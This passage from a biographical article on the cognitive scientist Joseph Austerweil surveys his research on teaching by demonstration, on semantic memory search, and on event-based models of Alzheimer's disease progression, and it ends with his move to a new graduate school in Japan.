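The first term is the ordinary reward for moving from state s to s′. The second is the change in the observer's belief in the true reward function, from b to b′, multiplied by κ, which represents how much the teacher cares about that change. If κ is 10, raising the observer's belief from 0.5 to 0.91 is worth about four points, as much as the penalty for two dangerous tiles. Unlike the earlier model, this one accounts for the penalties the teacher incurs. It can also describe long, repetitive demonstrations in which a tile means something different once the observer has seen it.

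With a model of teachers, one can also model an observer who expects to be taught. In the example with the orange tiles and α at 2, a teacher crosses orange 87% of the time if it is safe and 2% of the time if it is not. An observer who knows this and sees the teacher take the other route puts the probability that orange is safe at 11%, instead of 34%, because the teacher would probably have crossed orange to show that it was safe.

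*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020; published in a journal in 2021) developed this into a general account. It distinguishes instrumental planning, which aims to change the world, from belief-directed planning, which aims to change what an observer thinks. A father tying his daughter's shoes usually does both at once. The paper compares this to language. "I ate some of the pizza" is literally true if the speaker ate all of it, but a listener assumes that a helpful speaker would then have said "all". An action has no dictionary meaning, so its literal meaning has to be what it would reveal about someone who was only doing the task.

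A new experiment tested whether teachers rely on observers to read their intentions. Players crossed grids, losing one point for each step and ten for each red tile, and gaining 50 for reaching the goal. Green "jumper" tiles could carry them over the next tile, with a 75% chance if the jumpers were strong and 25% if they were weak. Eighty people played knowing whether their jumpers were strong or weak, and 41 of them also had to show this to a partner, winning or losing 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

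A teacher who thinks that observers only count successful jumps can jump where it is safe. But if observers also think about why people act, a jump toward a red tile is a much stronger signal, even if it fails, because only someone who trusts the jumper would try it. People who were teaching made about 0.7 more jumps per round than people who were just playing, and the odds that a given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. This is better evidence for belief-directed planning than the loops on the colored grid, because here teachers could lose points by teaching and a simpler theory of the observer predicted different behavior.

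When 320 other people watched these rounds, the teaching demonstrations more than doubled the odds of a correct answer. Telling observers about the teaching, which had helped slightly in the other experiment, had no effect this time (p = 0.90). Ho and colleagues think there may have been too little room for improvement, since the observers only had to choose between two answers.

The effect may be larger in young children. In a study by Ildikó Király and colleagues (2013), infants watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with her head. When the adult had first looked at the infant and called their name, infants were more likely to copy the head touch if her hands had been free than if she had been holding a blanket around herself. Without the greeting, the study found no detectable difference. In the model, an adult who is teaching with her hands free would use her head only if that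 mattered, whereas an adult whose hands were occupied had no other way to reach the light.

The paper explains two other sets of findings in the same way. In one, four-year-olds tried harder to pick up paperclips with a block if an adult had said "Look, watch this" and shown it working as a magnet than if the adult had placed it on the clips without comment. Both sets of results were already known, and the researchers had to choose which actions and goals to put in the model for each study. The explanations show that one theory can cover a wide range of cases, but they support it less strongly than a successful prediction would.

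### Should a machine assume that it is being taught?

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human*, argue that building robots to expect teaching can backfire, even if people do teach when they know a robot is watching. Suppose that orange is safe and a person is just walking to the goal. Half the time they will take the route that avoids orange. A robot that expects a lesson then becomes 89% sure that orange is costly, while a robot that takes the behavior literally is only 66% sure. A robot that makes the opposite mistake, taking a real lesson literally, just learns less from it than it could.

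Milli and Dragan prove a general version of this for any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff. Write U(person, robot) for the payoff, where the person is either doing or teaching and the robot interprets what it sees either literally or as teaching. Then

U(teaching, teaching) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(doing, literal) ≥ U(doing, teaching)

The first inequality holds because a robot that expects teaching is by definition the best partner for a teacher. The second holds because a teacher adapts to the literal robot, and so does at least as well with it as a doer, who ignores it. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a doer. The literal robot therefore has the better worst case. The proof does not show which robot does better on average, since that depends on how many people teach and how much each robot gains or loses.

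They used the data from the colored grid for this, with code and advice from Ho. A robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than a literal robot did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better than the robot that expected teaching even when people were trying to teach, although that difference was not significant. The model of teaching was good by the usual standards and predicted the teachers' moves better than the model of doing did.

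Part of the explanation is that only 70% of the people asked to teach fitted the model of teaching better than the model of doing. In simulations with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot programmed to expect teaching fell to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. The first robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so people must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified. Giving the robot a more accurate model of people did not help either. A model can get better at predicting moves that already reveal the answer while getting worse at predicting the ambiguous ones, which are those that matter for inference.

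This is consistent with the main result of 2016, in which a literal algorithm learned more from people who were teaching. Milli and Dragan's data also support that result, and they suggest making robots easier to teach rather than having them second-guess their teachers. They challenge only the further step of building the theory of teaching into the machine. In 2018, human observers did gain a little from knowing about the teaching, perhaps because people are more flexible than a fixed formula about what a lesson might look like.

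These machine results all come from 2010s algorithms tested on a grid with eight possible answers, so they are poor evidence of how a modern system would perform. Research on the problem continues, and *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), for example, draws on the same 2014 theory of teaching by example.

### Showing compared with telling

People can also teach by explaining. In *Show or Tell*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), working without Austerweil, compared explanation with demonstration in a game where a learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect valuable objects. An object's value depended on its color and shape. After each of ten rounds, a teacher who could see the values either sent the learner chat messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. Some teachers also saw the colors and shapes, as the learner did, and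 others saw only the values. The table gives the average final scores of 164 pairs.

| What the teacher saw | Chat | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Values, colors and shapes | 100 | 98 |
| Values only | 59 | 105 |

People who played alone also scored 59, so chat did not help on average when the teacher could not see what the learner saw. Demonstration worked equally well whether or not the teacher could see this, because a teacher can pick up the right object without knowing what it looks like to someone else. But demonstration conveyed less detail. Learners who had watched demonstrations tended to choose circles of any color, while those whose teachers could describe the objects learned that particular combinations, such as pink circles, were worth the most.

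*Show or tell* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the pattern with rules of varying complexity. Demonstration and language both worked for simple rules, such as "blue is good", but language did increasingly better as the rules became more complicated. Hiding the objects' features from the teacher again hurt language and had little effect on demonstration. The rules were all about visible features that have names, which favors language, so the comparison could come out differently for dance, sport or surgery.

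These games also raise doubt about how often people show in the 2016 paper's sense. Three quarters of the demonstrations in the second 2023 experiment simply achieved the highest possible score. In 2020 the teachers' own points did not count, so they could have picked up a bad object to teach something without penalty. Yet most just played as well as they could, and the researchers found no clear teaching strategy in the rest. Playing well may have been the best way to teach in eight seconds, especially for teachers who could not see the features they were supposed to teach. On the colored grid, people had unlimited penalty-free steps and only three colors to explain, which made it unusually easy to teach through the path they took.

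## Memory, disease and the move to Japan, 2012–2026

Alongside his research on learning and teaching, Austerweil studied how people retrieve what they already know. This work began at Berkeley with a dispute over how people list animals and later led to statistical models of Alzheimer's disease.

### Foraging and random walks

In a semantic fluency task, people list as many members of a category, such as animals, as they can in a few minutes. Clinicians use it to study memory problems in dementia. Answers tend to come in bursts of related words, such as "dog, cat, hamster", with a longer pause before the next burst. Hills, Jones and Todd (2012), in *Optimal Foraging in Semantic Memory*, compared this pattern to a bumblebee moving between patches of flowers.

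A forager wastes time by staying in a patch after food becomes hard to find, or by leaving too early and traveling more than it needs to. According to the marginal value theorem, a result from ecology, it should leave when its rate of finding food in the patch falls to its average rate overall, travel included. Suppose someone listing animals takes five seconds to find a new cluster, then one, two, three and six seconds to produce its first four names. Including the time to find the cluster, the average time per name is 6 seconds if they leave after one name, 4 seconds after two, 3.7 seconds after three and 4.25 seconds after four. They should leave after the third name, because the fourth would take much longer than the average.

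Hills and colleagues had 141 students at Indiana University type animal names for three minutes. The students produced 36.8 names on average. The researchers used an existing set of 22 categories, such as pets and African animals, to identify switches between clusters. For 132 of the students, the time taken to produce the last name before a switch did not differ significantly from their overall average. The first name after a switch took longer. Students whose timing departed further from the theorem's prediction listed fewer animals. The researchers concluded that people look for words similar to the last one until the cluster runs low, then switch to a more general cue, such as how common a word is.

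Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths (2012), in *Human memory search as a random walk in a semantic network*, showed that a search with no decision to switch could produce similar data. A semantic network models memory with concepts as points and associations as links between them. Theirs came from a study in which people said what a word brought to mind, such as "nurse" for "doctor", and contained 5,018 words, including 165 animals they could use. Their random walk starts at "animal" and keeps following links at random, much like the imaginary web surfer in PageRank, an algorithm behind the original Google search engine.

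The model lists an animal only the first time the walk reaches it. If the walk goes from "animal" to "dog", "house", "dog" again and then "cat", the list is "dog, cat". The gap between "dog" and "cat" is three steps, plus three for typing the letters of "cat". Long pauses can arise without any strategy, because the walk may revisit many animals already listed before it leaves the cluster.

The researchers ran four versions of the walk 1,000 times each. All four took longer than average to list the first animal in a cluster and less time to list the second, and walks that were slower overall were also slower just before a switch. The walks matched the Indiana students less closely on the link between good timing and long lists. Departures from the theorem's timing explained 1% to 10% of the variation in how many animals the walks listed, whereas the statistics for the students imply about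 19%.

In a longer paper, *Random Walks on Semantic Networks Can Resemble Optimal Foraging* (2015), Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths examined why Hills and colleagues had rejected a random walk. Hills and colleagues had represented memory as a space in which words are close together if they occur in similar contexts in Wikipedia. A random walk through that space did not produce the foraging pattern, but one on the association network did. The network put animals from the same cluster closer together, and a minimal model with only this cluster structure was enough to produce the main effects. The timing of people's answers therefore cannot show how they search their memory unless one already knows how it is organized.

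Jones, Hills and Todd (2015), in *Hidden Processes in Structural Representations*, replied that the comparison was unfair. How often people say "cat" in response to "dog" depends on how they retrieve words as well as on how memory is organized. A network built from such answers may already contain some of the retrieval process that the random walk was supposed to do without. They called this a "Turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. In the extreme case, one could build the network from the animal lists themselves and predict those lists perfectly without explaining anything. They suggested building a network and a space from the same text and testing both kinds of search on each.

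Later work has answered part of this objection. *Simple Search Algorithms on Semantic Networks Learned from Language Use* (2016) describes a network built from word meanings that a computer model had learned, with no human associations in it. A simple random walk still produced the foraging pattern, both on this network and on one made from an existing spatial model. In *Optimal Foraging in Memory Retrieval*, Moore (2025) found that modern word embeddings, which also represent words as points in a space, can approximate human foraging without complicated rules for accepting or rejecting words. Moore counts this in favor of Hills and colleagues. The result supports their choice of a spatial representation, but because it needs only simple search, it gives little support to their claim that people switch strategically.

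Austerweil returned to the question in 2023 with Jeffrey Zemla, a former member of his lab, and Diane Gooding. They gave the animal task to 746 people aged 25 to 69. According to their abstract, people on average switched clusters at close to the best time, and age did not affect how far they departed from it after controlling for general performance. The researchers argue that people adapt their search as they age, mainly to compensate for a general slowing.

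The result extends the foraging pattern well beyond students, but it does not distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict near-optimal timing. A random walk that took longer over every step would pause longer both within and between clusters, so it would still switch at about the right time relative to its own average, without any adaptation.

### Recovering a network from word lists

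The association network in the dispute was an average over many people. To study one person's memory, Zemla and Austerweil developed a method called U-INVITE, which they first presented in 2016 with two colleagues and described more fully in 2018. It assumes that people list words by taking a random walk through a network and leaving out repeats, and it estimates the network from the lists.

Suppose a person's network contains only "dog", "cat" and "lion", and every list starts with "dog". If "dog" is linked only to "cat", and "cat" is also linked to "lion", the walk must produce "dog, cat, lion". Adding a link between "dog" and "lion" would lower the probability of that list to one half, because the walk might go to "lion" first. One such list therefore favors the network without the extra link. But if the person later says "dog, lion, cat", the link must exist, because the walk could not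 otherwise reach "lion" before "cat". Several lists from the same person can reveal links that a single list would leave uncertain.

In simulations, U-INVITE recovered networks with few errors from a moderate amount of data. Zemla and Austerweil also showed that, with enough lists, it will find the true network if people search in the way it assumes. Whether people do search this way is disputed. Their own 2017 comparison of search models found that a random walk needed a priming component to best match how often people name particular animals and how they cluster them.

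In 2016, Yoed Kenett and Austerweil found that random walks on the networks of highly creative people reached more distinct words than walks on the networks of less creative people. But in a 2020 study of bilingualism, Austerweil and other colleagues estimated a network for each participant and found evidence against any association between network structure and creativity. They suggested that outdated estimation methods or statistical noise might explain some of the published findings.

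In 2019, Zemla and Austerweil applied network analysis to Alzheimer's disease, using word lists collected from patients and healthy people over time. The patients' networks had more links, distributed more randomly, than those of healthy people. The researchers suggest that false associations between unrelated concepts could make the right word harder to find. Adding information from the networks to the usual counts of words and repetitions improved predictions of diagnosis.

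The better predictions are useful even though the explanation for them is less certain. A patient who loses track and names an unrelated animal will appear to have an extra link in memory, even if the patient's associations are intact. Jones and colleagues had raised the same difficulty, that behavior reflects both what is stored in memory and how a person searches it.

### The order in which a disease progresses

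Besides word lists, doctors can use proteins in spinal fluid, the size of brain regions, and scores on memory tests to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease. Knowing which of these measures becomes abnormal first could help with early diagnosis, but following patients for years is expensive, and many datasets have only one visit per patient. Austerweil worked on this problem with Hongtao Hao, a doctoral student in computer science at Wisconsin.

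They use event-based models, which infer the order from single visits. An event is the change of one measurement from normal to abnormal, and a patient's stage is the number of events so far. If the order is amyloid, tau (two proteins involved in Alzheimer's disease), then brain volume, a patient at stage two should have abnormal amyloid and tau but normal brain volume. For N measurements numbered according to a proposed order S, the probability of a patient's data X is

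P(X | S) = Σₖ P(k) × [p(x₁ | abnormal) × … × p(xₖ | abnormal)] × [p(xₖ₊₁ | normal) × … × p(x_N | normal)]

The sum covers every possible stage k because nobody knows the patient's true stage.

Suppose each measurement is right nine times out of ten, all three stages are equally likely, and a patient has abnormal amyloid and tau but normal brain volume. These results have a probability of about 0.30 under the order above, but only 0.03 if brain volume came first, followed by amyloid and tau. Swapping amyloid and tau gives the same 0.30, so their order has to be inferred from patients with only one of the two abnormal. Twelve measurements have about 479 million possible orders, so the program starts with a random one and repeatedly tries swapping two measurements. It keeps swaps that make the data more probable, and occasionally accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

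*Stage-Aware Event-Based Modeling (SA-EBM) for Disease Progression* (Hao, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2025) made two main changes to earlier models. The new model estimates how many patients are at each stage, and it keeps revising what counts as a normal or abnormal value while it searches for the order. Hao and colleagues tested it on 9,000 synthetic datasets with known answers, including some they designed to break the model's assumptions. Each dataset had 50 to 1,000 participants, of whom 10% to 90% were healthy. They reported that the model put an average of 19% of pairs of measurements in the wrong order, compared with 32% to 37% for four earlier methods. Its average error in assigning people to stages was 0.62 stages, compared with 1.22 to 1.80 for the others.

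They also applied the model to patients in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large American research project. The first analysis left out a standard adjustment of brain volumes for head size, and adding it changed the estimated order of disease events. In the corrected results, amyloid and tau become abnormal first, then cognition declines, and brain regions shrink last. One older method gave the same general order, but Hao and colleagues found that it placed too many people with early mild cognitive impairment in late stages. The stage-aware model placed them in early stages with healthy people, and placed people with Alzheimer's disease in late stages.

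Hao and Austerweil (2025), in *Bayesian Event-Based Model for Disease Subtype and Stage Inference*, extended the approach to groups of patients whose disease progresses in different orders. On synthetic data, their model beat SuStaIn, the standard method, by 27% at finding these orders and by 56% at assigning patients to groups.

Many patients also have more than one disease. Hao and Austerweil (2025), in *Joint Progression Modeling (JPM)*, cite autopsy research in which 45.8% of people with a clinical diagnosis of probable Alzheimer's disease had mixed pathologies. Few datasets contain enough of these patients to work out a joint order from scratch. The joint model therefore starts with the order for each disease alone and uses both to form a prior:

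P(joint order | data, single-disease orders) ∝ P(data | joint order) × P(joint order | single-disease orders)

If cognition declines before the hippocampus shrinks in one disease but afterward in the other, the prior may not specify which happens first. Data from patients with both diseases can then help determine the order of these two events, while the prior still supplies the parts of the order that the two diseases share.

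Across 4,050 synthetic datasets, the joint model's benefit depended on how Hao and Austerweil generated the joint order. In the best conditions, it put about 15% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 19% for the stage-aware model. In other conditions it did no better, and some versions did worse. The test on real patients included only 37 people with both Alzheimer's disease and vascular dementia, which results from damage to blood vessels. The plain stage-aware model and one version of the joint model gave the most plausible orders.

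The researchers judged plausibility by agreement with earlier research, because nobody knows the true order. They had also chosen the more plausible of two runs for vascular dementia. The real data therefore provide little independent evidence that the joint model is more accurate.

*TEMPO* (Hao and Austerweil, 2026) replaced the search over orders with a transformer, the kind of neural network used in large language models. Hao and Austerweil trained it on synthetic patients whose order of events and stages they knew. On 450 new synthetic datasets with 12 measurements, the transformer put 5.7% of pairs of events in the wrong order, compared with 12.1% for the stage-aware model. With 100 measurements, it took less than a second per dataset, while the stage-aware model took 55 minutes. The transformer can also estimate how far apart events are on a relative timescale, which the earlier models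 could not do from single visits.

Those accuracy figures come from networks tested on the same kind of synthetic data they were trained on. When Hao and Austerweil tested each of the nine networks on all nine kinds of data, the best network put an average of 11.6% of pairs in the wrong order and the worst 17.8%. Most of the advantage over the stage-aware model therefore depends on training with the right assumptions about the disease, and nobody knows which assumptions are right for real patients.

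For the ADNI patients, TEMPO gave a different order from the corrected stage-aware analysis. It placed shrinkage in regions around the temporal lobe first, followed by cognitive decline and abnormal amyloid, with abnormal tau late. Hao and Austerweil describe this as an empirical order for the people in that dataset and caution against treating it as a definitive timeline of Alzheimer's disease. Their caution is justified because two of their own models gave different orders for data from the same project.

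### Japan and public statements about AI

Austerweil continued this research after leaving Wisconsin for the Chiba Institute of Technology in June 2025. According to the Austerweil Lab, he joined as a founding faculty member of a new graduate school, the School of Design and Science, and began setting up the Computational Mind Laboratory. He was to work at the institute's Henkaku Center until the school's planned opening in April 2026. By June 2026 the school had first-year students.

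In *Open Graduate Positions at New Graduate School of Design & Science*, Austerweil (2025) invited applications to the school's master's and doctoral programs, which are taught in English. The notice lists his field as "cognition & machine learning". The other founding faculty work on subjects such as artificial life, digital governance and speculative futures, and students can study topics including AI, systems design and digital law.

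His public statements about AI are brief. On his University of Wisconsin–Madison profile, he says he focuses on "how and when people solve problems better than machines", a question close to the one that drew him from computer science to psychology as an undergraduate. In June 2026 he posted another admissions notice, *Designing in the age of AI* (2026), which says that AI "is no longer just a tool" and is becoming a foundational medium for research, design and social change. The school's admissions office signed the notice, so it gives the school's outlook, not necessarily his own.

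The 2026 notice lists AI governance among the subjects students can explore. Neither the profile nor the two notices state a position on AI risk, alignment or regulation. Austerweil, Malle and Scheutz argued in 2015 that robots need to learn human norms, but their argument does not address those wider questions either.
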